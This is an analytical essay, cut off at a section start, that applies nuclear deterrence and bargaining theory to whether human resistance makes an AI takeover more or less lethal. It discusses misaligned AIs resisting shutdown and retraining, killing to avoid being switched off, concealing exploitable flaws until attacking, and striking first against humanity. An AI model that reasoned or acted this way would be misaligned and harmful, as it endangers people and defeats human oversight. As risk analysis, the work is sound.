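# Whether Human Capacity to Resist Makes an AI Takeover More or Less Lethal

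## What is in dispute, and what would count as more or less lethal?

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human goals seize control of the world from people. The question here is whether people's ability to resist would raise or lower the death toll. People can switch computers off, protect themselves against weapons and hit back after an attack. Those abilities might persuade an AI to leave people alone, but they might also give it a reason to kill a great many of them.

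Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends the hopeful view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI quietly spreads biological weapons through major cities, triggers them, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replies that cleaner air, fast detection of infections and stronger immune defences would make such a clean victory much less realistic. He argues that people would not have to win, because "a high probability of an attack even partially failing" would be enough to discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position.

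The opposing view is that the same human strength makes a takeover more lethal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI that kills one chief executive for trying to shut it down and then faces reprisals from a much broader coalition. An attack that leaves the other side able to regroup invites a devastating counterattack, so an AI that attacks at all has good reason to disable its opponents permanently. Those opponents include anyone the AI expects to side with the company that owns it, which Salib and Goldstein think could mean all of humanity.

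We can call these the deterrence claim and the first-strike claim. The deterrence claim is about whether an AI attacks, while the first-strike claim is also about how thorough the attack would be. They do not flatly contradict each other, because an AI could easily become less likely to attack but more thorough if it did.

### Misaligned AI, takeover and resistance

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers and humanity want. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it, because developers do not write goals directly into modern AI systems. They reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that was rewarded for hitting balloons along the course of a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, and ignored the race.

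That failure hurt nobody, but the danger comes with AIs that can plan, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after shutdown. If humans discover that an AI has the wrong goal, they will want to turn it off or retrain it, which gives the AI a reason to stop them.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most careful definition of takeover. Misaligned AIs take over when they seize effectively all power by means other than payment or trade in which they largely keep their side of the deals. An AI that grew rich by selling medicines and honoured its contracts would not have taken over, however much it owned.

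Capacity to resist covers everything that lets humans stop, survive or punish an attack. These abilities work differently, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

Stopping an AI means preventing it from carrying out its plan: cutting the power to a data centre, retraining the system, or catching it before it acts. Surviving means that people stay alive and organised even though the attack has gone ahead, thanks to air filters, food stores or networks that keep working. Punishing means making the AI worse off afterwards, for instance by wrecking the chips and power stations it needs. An air filter threatens nothing that an AI might value, but shutdown or retraining, which an engineer regards as routine maintenance, would defeat everything a misaligned AI was trying to achieve. Salib and Goldstein so define a human "attack" on an AI broadly enough to include both.

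The same asset can serve more than one of these purposes. People who control a region's electricity can use that control early to stop an AI or late to punish it. Survival also helps with the other two purposes, since people who live through a first attack may be able to shut down what remains of the AI or take revenge on it. An AI that fears the people protected by an air filter may therefore see the filter as a threat.

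### Counting the deaths

Lethality here means the share of people expected to die, counting both the chance of an attack and the deaths if it comes. It has a part for the attack and a part for what follows a successful one:

$$L = a \cdot d + a \cdot s \cdot f$$

In this formula, $a$ is the chance that a misaligned AI attempts a takeover, and $d$ is the share of people who die in the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The chance of success is $s$, and $f$ is the further share who die once the AI is in control.

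The last term covers deaths after the fighting ends. Greenblatt gives two main reasons why people might still die then. An AI in full control might build so many factories and power plants that the planet becomes uninhabitable, killing people as a by-product. An AI with incomplete control might exterminate most people to improve its odds of keeping power. The second reason is the first-strike claim applied at a later stage, when the survivors still pose a slight threat to the AI.

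The count should also include deaths from failed takeover attempts. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts could kill many people on the way to an eventual takeover, and that having many different rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death. He estimates that around half of the people now living would die if misaligned AIs took over, though he calls this very speculative. That figure assumes a takeover, so it leaves out $a$, the quantity that the deterrence claim is mostly about.

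A measure can push these terms in opposite directions. In an invented example, the chance of an attempt without the measure is 20%, the attempt itself kills 10% of people, it succeeds half the time, and success leads to the deaths of another 30%. Lethality is then 0.20 × (0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30), or 5%. Now suppose governments build a large network of armed shelters. The AI doubts it can win cleanly, so the chance of an attempt falls to 10%, and the chance of success falls to 40%. But an AI that attacks anyway has to deal with the shelters, so the attempt itself now kills 50% of people. Lethality becomes 0.10 × (0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30), or 6.2%.

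So the shelters halve the expected number of attacks but raise the expected number of deaths. With these figures, they save lives on balance only if the attempt itself kills less than 38% of people. Nobody knows the real values, and other inputs would reverse the result. The same shelter can both deter the AI and make an attack bloodier, so neither effect alone settles whether to build it.

Human capacity to resist can make an AI either more or less likely to attempt a takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that collects a steady reward for as long as it runs. Humans may shut it down in any period, but it can accept a one-off loss to remove that risk permanently. Takeover becomes more attractive to the AI as the chance of shutdown rises, and less attractive as the loss from conflict grows. Greater human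 strength could plausibly increase both. The model also assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, so it cannot account for defences that make attempts fail, which Buterin's argument relies on.

Lethality is only one measure of how bad an outcome is. Greenblatt points out that humans who survived a takeover would still have lost control of their future, which would probably go much worse as a result. A population with no means of resistance might lose its freedom with few deaths, so someone who fully accepts the first-strike claim could still prefer to keep the means to fight.

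### Three levels of AI power

How much any of this matters depends on how strong the AI is relative to humanity. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels.

Low-power systems are those that humans can reliably control, however sharply the two sides' interests conflict. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, which its owner could turn off instantly. The example is dated, since they report in the same article that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. When AI systems are low-power, more human capacity to resist is better. An attack would almost certainly fail, so the AI gains nothing by trying, and a provoked AI can do little harm.

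High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. By Salib and Goldstein's demanding standard, such an AI would need cheap weapons that devastate people, leave the world's resources intact, and work too fast for anyone to destroy those resources out of spite. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills. They don't need to reason strategically about the ants, because the ants can't harm them enough to deter them. Human threats would neither deter nor frighten such an AI, so the death toll would depend on its goals.

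The authors differ on what follows from that. Salib and Goldstein write that people are dead either way. Greenblatt thinks that even a tiny preference for keeping humans alive might save most of them from the AI's industrial growth, since sparing them would take so few resources.

Moderate-power systems lie in the wide range between, with abilities at roughly human level, give or take a large margin. They have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict could also destroy them. The dispute is sharpest here because the premises of both claims hold. Humans are strong enough to make an attack dangerous for the AI, so deterrence could work, but they are also strong enough to shut the AI down, which gives it a reason to remove that threat.

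The levels describe an AI's power relative to humanity's, so human choices can change them. Buterin calls the ease with which a leading AI could eliminate everyone else "a knob" that people can tune. Good enough defences might turn an otherwise high-power AI into a moderate-power one. He treats this as purely a gain, and it probably does reduce the chance of a successful takeover, but its effect on the death toll is less clear. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people while taking over, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Reducing an AI from high to moderate power could therefore lower $a$ and $s$ while raising $d$.

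### The vocabulary of deterrence

The terms for both claims come from the study of war between states. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to retaliate. A shop that prosecutes every thief relies on it, because even if the thief leaves with the goods, being taken to court makes the theft not worthwhile. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as when the shop keeps its watches in a locked cabinet. Buterin's argument relies on denial, though he does not use the term. He argues that the AI holds back because its weapons would probably not be enough for the attack to succeed.

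Punishment depends more than denial on how the attacker reasons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that punishment requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid them, and that a highly capable AI outside human control may not respond in that way. Salib and Goldstein separately argue that an AI that already expects humans to shut it down or erase its goals cannot be much worse off, so a further penalty would add little. Both objections apply less to denial, because defences can hinder even an attacker that does not respond to threats of punishment, though it must notice the defences before they can change its plans.

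*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that when nuclear states can credibly threaten retaliation, each needs a stronger reason to strike first. States still sometimes strike first, for one of two reasons that are easy to confuse.

A preemptive attack is one that a side makes because it expects the other to attack very soon. For example, a man in an argument sees the other man draw back his fist, and punches first. The argument may not have been worth fighting over, and he may be wrong that the other man was about to hit him. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make rival states quick to attack in a crisis.

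A preventive attack is one that a side makes now because it expects to be in a worse position later. For example, an established bakery might start a price war against a newcomer while the newcomer is still small, even though the bakery knows the newcomer has planned no move against it. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. He expects AI capabilities to keep growing, which makes humanity the declining side and gives it a motive for a preventive attack. The AI may foresee this and strike first. An individual AI can also be the declining side if its owner is about to replace it with a newer system.

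Preemptive and preventive attacks by an AI call for different remedies. Proof that nobody plans a shutdown this week would remove the reason for a preemptive attack but not for a preventive one, which responds to a more distant threat, such as a shutdown next year.

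## When does the power to strike back prevent a first strike, and when does it invite one?

A country can deter an attack only with the weapons it would still have afterwards. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons, and many strategists had concluded that all-out war was almost impossible because whoever started it would perish too. Wohlstetter disagreed because a sensible attacker would aim first at the weapons that the victim meant to use in reply.

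### Weapons that survive an attack

The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought ten hydrogen bombs were terrible enough that only a madman would attack even then. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites, in shelters that could survive any bomb unless they were inside its crater, a bomber's chance of surviving would be around one in a million.

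Survivable forces could still do terrible damage after a first strike, whereas a well-planned first strike could destroy vulnerable ones. This difference matters more than the number of weapons. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), Thomas Schelling reckons that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving. Adding vulnerable bombers also cost far more than destroying them. By Wohlstetter's figures, a squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

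Surviving a first strike is only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must also be affordable and reasonably safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy its targets. A submarine hides well, but its crew may never get the order. Hermann, writing about American and Soviet forces in the 1980s, reports general agreement among specialists that both countries would be safer if their command systems, as well as their weapons, could survive an attack. Shelters make the targets much harder to destroy. Wohlstetter estimated that killing half the population of a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton bombs if the city had no shelters and about 60 if it had blast shelters.

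Wohlstetter also denied that the prospect of heavy losses would always deter a first strike. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders someday faced defeat in a smaller war, revolts in allied countries, or what looked like an approaching American attack, striking first could seem less risky than holding back.

### The condition for striking first

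Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, turned this comparison of risks into a formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He presented the work partly as a way to make Wohlstetter's argument precise. In simpler notation than Ellsberg's, let $P$ be the value of peace to a country, $F$ the value of striking first, and $S$ the value of being struck first. Let $q$ be the country's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike.

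If the country waits, it gets peace with probability $1-q$ and suffers an attack with probability $q$. Waiting is therefore worth

$$(1-q)P + qS.$$

Striking is worth $F$, which for simplicity is the same whatever the other side was planning. Striking is better when $F$ is larger than the value of waiting, and rearranging gives

$$q > \frac{P-F}{P-S}.$$

Ellsberg calls the right-hand side the critical risk. A country strikes if it thinks an attack on itself is more likely than that.

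When both countries' forces are vulnerable, the one that strikes first destroys most of the other's weapons and suffers little, while the other loses everything. With invented values of $P=100$ for peace, $F=80$ for striking first and $S=0$ for being struck first, the threshold is $(100-80)/(100-0)$, or 0.2. Both countries prefer peace to any war, yet either would attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 20%.

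If the forces can instead survive a first strike, retaliation comes whoever goes first. Striking first is then nearly as bad as being struck, say $F=10$ and $S=5$, and the threshold rises to $90/95$, or about 0.95. A leader would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming before launching one, and a doubtful radar signal does not give that certainty. If $F$ and $S$ were equal, a leader would have no reason to strike first even when certain of an attack.

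The formula also covers preventive attacks, because a country that expects its position to worsen puts a lower value on peace, $P$. In the vulnerable case, if $P$ drops from 100 to 85, the threshold drops from 0.2 to about 0.06, and if $P$ falls below 80, the country attacks even when $q$ is zero. In the survivable case, the threshold is still about 0.89 when $P$ falls to 50. Survivable forces therefore discourage attacks driven by pessimism about the future as well as those driven by panic, but they cannot prevent an attack if peace becomes worse than war.

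Ellsberg's best example is the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which were meant to deter and which the United States was preparing to base in Europe in the late 1950s, within easy range of the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter had explained why they would be poor weapons for retaliation. Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as at intercontinental range. The missiles also used liquid oxygen, which could not stay in them for long, so crews could not keep them ready to fire at once.

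Such missiles would do little after a Soviet first strike but could do a great deal in an American one, so they leave the Soviet $F$ almost unchanged and sharply lower the Soviet $S$. If the Soviet values had been $P=100$, $F=50$ and $S=30$, the threshold would have been about 0.71. Lowering $S$ to zero reduces the threshold to 0.5, which makes the Soviet Union readier to attack. The missiles also raise the American $F$, which lowers the American threshold and gives Soviet leaders more reason to expect a strike. Submarines and hardened missile sites have the opposite effect because they lower the enemy's $F$ without adding much to what their owner could gain by going first.

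However, weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate make war worse for both populations if deterrence fails. Schelling notes that measures against surprise attack protect weapons rather than people, and that the weapons they protect are the ones most destructive to people. Ellsberg acknowledges this conflict between preventing a war and limiting its damage. He suggests that guaranteed retaliation may reduce the chance of war enough to make up for the worse outcome, but that depends on how much less likely war becomes and how much worse it would be.

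### How far fear feeds on itself

So far $q$ has been a given number, but each side's fear of attack depends on what it thinks the other side fears. Schelling starts from a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. It seems a small fear could grow through these layers of suspicion until one of them fires.

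Schelling built a model to see whether rational players would behave like this. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has some chance of attacking even though it should not, because of madness, an accident or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these chances.

When the chance is 20% for each side, peace is still the better bet and both hold back. When it is 80% for each, both attack at once. With these payoffs, the dividing line is 50%. (Ellsberg's formula would put it at a third, because he counts striking as equally good whether or not the opponent is attacking at the same moment.) Below the line, the basic risk alone would not make either side shoot, and each knows this about the other, so fear adds nothing to the original danger. If one side is over the line, the other attacks in self-defence,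 and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

The gradual spiral returns when people react out of nervousness instead of calculation, or when rational governments rely on imperfect warning systems. An operator who requires less evidence before reporting an attack is less likely to miss a bomber, but more likely to mistake a seagull for one and start a war. As the danger of being attacked rises, a government has reason to accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other government sees this and accepts weaker evidence too.

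Depending on the numbers, this process either stabilizes or keeps escalating. Even when it stabilizes, both sides accept more false alarms than they would if they decided jointly. Schelling shows that two sides with identical warning systems and equal chances of deliberate attack could be better off if they agreed to have no warning systems.

A country can therefore gain by making its enemy feel safer. Schelling compares this to two business partners who distrust each other, so each keeps a padlock on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a country might pay to improve its enemy's alarm system, or visibly give up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

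### Powell's case against the simple spiral

The political scientist Robert Powell took the argument against automatic escalation further in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989). He studied games in which going first brings an advantage but no one ever attacks. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantage, which is only one of several factors that together determine whether a crisis is stable.

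His chapter *Stability and the lack of control*, put online in 2009, gives a numerical condition for a class of such games. With $M$ nuclear powers, a crisis is completely stable if the threshold for striking first is higher than $(M-1)/M$, which is one half for two powers. One explanation is that only one side can go first. If each will strike only when it thinks it is more likely than not to be struck, they cannot both be right that the odds are that high. At least one would rather wait, and once the other realises this, it has no reason to strike either.

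The survivable forces, with their threshold of 0.95, pass that test easily. The vulnerable forces fail because both sides could correctly see a 40% chance of being struck first. Powell's conditions are sufficient for stability but may not be necessary, so failing the test does not mean that war will follow. The required threshold also rises with the number of powers, to above two thirds for three powers and above nine tenths for ten.

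Powell's result shows that a first-strike advantage does not always make a crisis unstable, but it does not show that survivable forces end the danger. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) starts from the problem that a deliberate nuclear attack is suicidal if both sides can retaliate, so neither can credibly threaten one. Schelling's solution was what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. A state can let a crisis or a small war continue, knowing that everyone may lose control of it, until one side finds the risk too great and gives in.

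Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it will accept in order to prevail. If everyone knows which side has more resolve, the weaker side gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Because a missile shield lets a country push harder, Powell finds that a shield would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the country that built it, unless the shield is extremely effective.

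The 1962 Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of brinkmanship. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that leading officials thought war could come without anyone deliberately starting it, and that they accepted some of that risk and used it to put pressure on Moscow. But Trachtenberg, and the political scientist Richard Betts in his wider study of nuclear crises, took brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to run risks, which the evidence does not show. Powell answers that the theory requires no such eagerness, because leaders may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more.

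Powell seems right about what his theory implies, but that flexibility also makes it hard to test. Stein (1995) reports that Betts found large gaps between American leaders' memories of their nuclear threats and the records. Statistical work has not settled the question either. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that some studies find nuclear weapons have no effect on crisis outcomes, while others find a limited or substantial effect. The article attributes this disagreement to differences between crises in how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control events.

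### Why a costlier war can be more likely

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) shows that making war more terrible can make it more common. In the paper's model, two players each hold part of a disputed territory. Each can leave things alone or make an irreversible move to seize more. If both move, they fight. If only one moves, the other can concede or fight.

Suppose the players are equally strong, the whole territory is worth 1, and going first adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning. A player who fights back when challenged has a 40% chance of winning everything but also suffers losses from the war. If those losses are 0.1, fighting back is worth 0.3, so the challenger must leave the victim land worth at least 0.3 to avoid a war. If the losses rise to 0.3, fighting back is worth only 0.1, and the challenger can demand far more. Higher losses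 therefore make both players more tempted to challenge, and war breaks out when they happen to challenge at the same time.

Once the cost of war reaches 0.4, the victim would rather surrender everything than fight. The challenger cannot extract any more, so raising the cost further only discourages war. The chance of war therefore rises with its cost up to 0.4 and falls after that.

Baliga and Sjöström connect this with the stability-instability paradox, in which the fear of a great war makes smaller provocations safer. The usual test case is South Asia, where India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, describes a debate between the political scientists Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly over whether the war happened because of the tests or in spite of them.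 One case can hardly settle that question. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four recent books that make the broader case that states with nuclear weapons go on competing hard even when neither could survive a war. The review replies that the fear of escalating by accident still holds them back.

The model describes demands better than it describes surprise attacks, because a player who makes no challenge can always avoid war by conceding, which is impossible once the enemy has launched its missiles. Baliga and Sjöström note in a footnote that if the players feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make each side more aggressive the more it expected aggression from the other. People would then attack from fear, as in Schelling's burglar example. In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, when that cost is high, people push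 forward because they expect the other side to back down.

### Jervis's two variables

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked more generally when states can protect themselves without alarming each other. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states often have no equally harmless defense. Britain needed a large navy to keep its trade routes open, and it could use the same navy to blockade other countries. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends mainly on two things.

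The first factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis splits this into a question about money and a question about timing. If a dollar spent on attack can defeat more than a dollar's worth of defences, states will race to arm. If existing forces do better by attacking than by waiting, states will be tempted to strike in a crisis. The threshold formula captures the second question, about timing.

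The other variable is whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Neighbours have little reason to fear a fortress, because it can't be used to invade, but a tank division can be used for defence or attack. The worst situation is when attack has the advantage and weapons don't reveal their owner's intentions, because even a peaceful state must then prepare in ways that look like preparations for war. When defence has the advantage and the difference is clear, states that only want to keep what they have can all be fairly safe.

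By Schelling's reasoning, a nuclear missile that can hit only cities is defensive, since it gives its owner no reason to strike first. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles is threatening, even though it might kill fewer people.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, later qualified this optimism. When defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, even one that hopes to expand later, so buying them proves little about a state's intentions. A state would have to make large concessions to show that it means no harm.

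Jervis illustrates his argument with the outbreak of the First World War. The great powers expected a short war that the attacker would win, because Prussia's wars half a century earlier had gone that way. Each side believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, the slow process of calling up reservists and sending them to the front by train. So once war seemed likely, the armies rushed to attack. The navies served the same governments in the same quarrel, but they did not rush, because everybody knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns would punish an attacking fleet.

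The comparison is persuasive, though historians and political scientists disagree about how much it explains. A collection from the Belfer Center at Harvard includes several sides of the argument. Stephen Van Evera argued that a mistaken "cult of the offensive" did much to cause the First World War. Scott Sagan answered that governments had sound reasons for offensive plans, since a purely defensive army could not rescue an ally. If Sagan is right, a better understanding of machine guns and trenches would not have been enough to stop the armies from attacking. Either way, the generals acted on their beliefs about attack and defence, and fighting in the trenches soon proved those beliefs badly wrong.

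### What the theory takes for granted about the two sides

The formula treats each side as a single decision-maker that can put a value on peace, on striking and on being struck. Schelling knew that a government's decision involves several people with different values and different guesses about the enemy, so the result may depend on who takes part. Ellsberg likewise allowed that an attack might come from a miscalculation, a sudden change of circumstances or an unauthorised subordinate, even when waiting was better according to his formula. He thought a wide margin in favour of peace would make such attacks less likely, though it could not rule them out.

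Each side must also know what the other cares about. A threat deters only if carrying it out would do more damage than the opponent is willing to accept, and a government can easily misjudge how much that is. The superpowers may have stayed at peace because neither wanted to attack, so their long peace does not prove that they judged it correctly.

Retaliation has to be believable as well as physically possible. The victim's leaders may see no point in killing millions once their own country is in ruins, and the attacker may count on that. Automatic systems such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter were one response. The victim also has to know whom to punish. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a mischievous third party might start a war between two others through an act that neither can trace.

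Both sides must find peace worth keeping. Ellsberg warned against taking this for granted, since no reassurance about $q$ will restrain a side that prefers even a destructive war to the future it expects. The theory works best when both sides find the present situation tolerable and expect it to remain so.

Finally, both sides are states, which are hard to destroy. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A country that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis thought this was one of the main reasons states live together more peacefully than people would without government. The easier a party is to destroy, the more reason it has to attack at the slightest provocation.

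## Under what conditions would a misaligned AI attack rather than wait or compromise?

Ellsberg's formula compares war with the existing peace. But the two sides can also change the terms of that peace, and because war destroys things they both want, some compromise should usually be better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats the central puzzle about war as why it happens anyway. He imagines two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so even a split of $35 and $65 would leave both better off.

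Goldstein applies the same reasoning to humans and AIs competing for the world's resources. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the total to each side. Any deal that leaves the AI with between 40% and 60% is then better for both sides than war.

More generally, let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning and $d$ the share of resources that war destroys. The least that the two sides would accept adds up to

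$$p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-d) = 1-d,$$

which leaves $d$ to bargain over. So the room for a deal is exactly as large as the share that war would destroy.

Being able to stop the AI therefore improves the human bargaining position, while being able to destroy what the AI wants makes agreement easier to reach. If better defences cut the AI's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, the deals both sides would accept give the AI between 24% and 44% of the resources. Humans get better terms, but the range is no wider than before. If humans could instead ensure that a war destroyed 40% of the resources, and the AI's chance of winning stayed at 50%, the range would widen to between 30% and 70%.

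However, someone has to offer the deal. In this model, a side prefers war whenever it expects to get more from fighting than it has now. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI is now its owner's property, and the owner wants all the value the AI can produce. A misaligned AI may therefore have almost none of what it wants. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a 10% chance of winning is worth 8% of the original total, which could still be more than the AI has. If humans offer nothing, the AI will prefer peace only if they leave it almost no chance of winning.

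### Disagreement about who would win

These calculations assume that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects fighting to yield 56% of the original resources and will not settle for less, so their demands add up to 112% and no deal can satisfy both. A deal is still possible if they are only mildly overconfident. If each side puts its chance at 60%, their demands add up to 96%. No deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 125%.

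Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs would find it unusually hard to judge their odds in a war against each other. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. Humans and AIs have never fought a war before, and familiar weapons may not work, since a biological weapon does nothing to software. Developers cannot read a trained system's plans from its inner workings, and the system may behave differently in new conditions than it did in testing.

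All this makes the outcome uncertain, but Goldstein concedes that both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He gives three reasons why they might disagree. The two sides may analyse evidence differently. People who think of AIs as docile tools may assume they would win and never consider bargaining. And each side has a motive to bluff.

Fearon is stricter about what counts as an explanation. Rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement can last only if one side knows something the other does not and has a reason to keep it secret. His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it just said its forces were good. Japan would have been more convincing if it had explained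 how it planned to win, but that would have made winning less likely.

This problem could be worse for a misaligned AI. Suppose it has found a flaw in the software that runs power grids. Telling engineers about the flaw might persuade them to take the AI seriously, but they would fix the flaw and probably retrain the AI. It therefore has good reason to say nothing until it attacks. Humans have a similar problem with secret defences, which make them more confident without making the AI any less so. Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily useful abilities, wargames, and research into how AI systems work internally. These would help humans estimate the odds even if the AI stays silent, though the AI would learn nothing from them about human strength.

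### Deals that one side will not keep

Humans and AIs might agree on the odds of winning a war today and still fight because those odds will change. Suppose that they will divide the world's resources now and again in ten years, and that a war now would settle both divisions. The AI has a 30% chance of winning today and will have a 90% chance in ten years. As before, war destroys a fifth of the resources.

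If humans fight now, they can expect 0.56 from each division, or 1.12 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most everything today, which is worth 1. In ten years it will need to leave them only 0.08, because that is all they could then expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, so they attack whatever the AI offers. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 80%, peace would be worth up to 1.16 and a deal would be possible.

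The figures are invented, but the logic is Fearon's. In his account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, whether or not it also fears a later attack. The rising side does not want a war while it is weak, so it would gladly promise to stay generous, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI. Language models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly as the models grew, and AIs that help to build better AIs could speed up progress. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because gradual change would let the two sides adjust their terms. A deal to limit how far the AI may improve itself would still shift power towards the AI through any improvement it allowed. A deal over an off-switch would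 shift power towards humans, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker.

A large first-strike advantage can also make a deal impossible to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. In the terms used above, suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30% chance if humans do. Each side can expect 0.56 from attacking first, so together they again want 112% of what exists, although this time neither is mistaken.

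Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make other disputes more dangerous by leaving less room for a deal. The problem may be worse between humans and AIs, because a successful shutdown could take only minutes to end an AI's ability to respond. No army in 1914 could do anything similar to its enemy.

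### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model the danger as a simple game. Humans and a misaligned AI each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack or to ignore the other and pursue their own goals. The AI's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

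If humans are going to attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans are going to leave it alone, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1000 each when they could have had 3000 each by leaving each other alone.

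These payoffs rest on four assumptions: a successful attacker gets resources that the other side would have used; attacks destroy some of what there is to win; attacking is better than being attacked; and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, so exact values, such as 3000 for peace, don't have to be accurate.

Salib and Goldstein assume that any attack would be all-out, but they acknowledge that this is disputable. If the victim could not credibly threaten a devastating second strike, the attacker would have less reason to be so thorough.

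Salib and Goldstein also mention two other games that might fit. In an assurance game, each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it, and attacks only out of fear. In a game of chicken, war is so terrible that each side would rather give in than fight back. Salib and Goldstein choose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and because it is the hardest of these problems to solve. Choosing the hardest problem makes sense for lawyers who want a remedy that works in the worst case, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs would face that problem.

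### What retaliation changes

Salib and Goldstein's game can also show how effective retaliation would have to be. The calculations that follow, which are not theirs, change the game's payoffs to represent humans' ability to retaliate.

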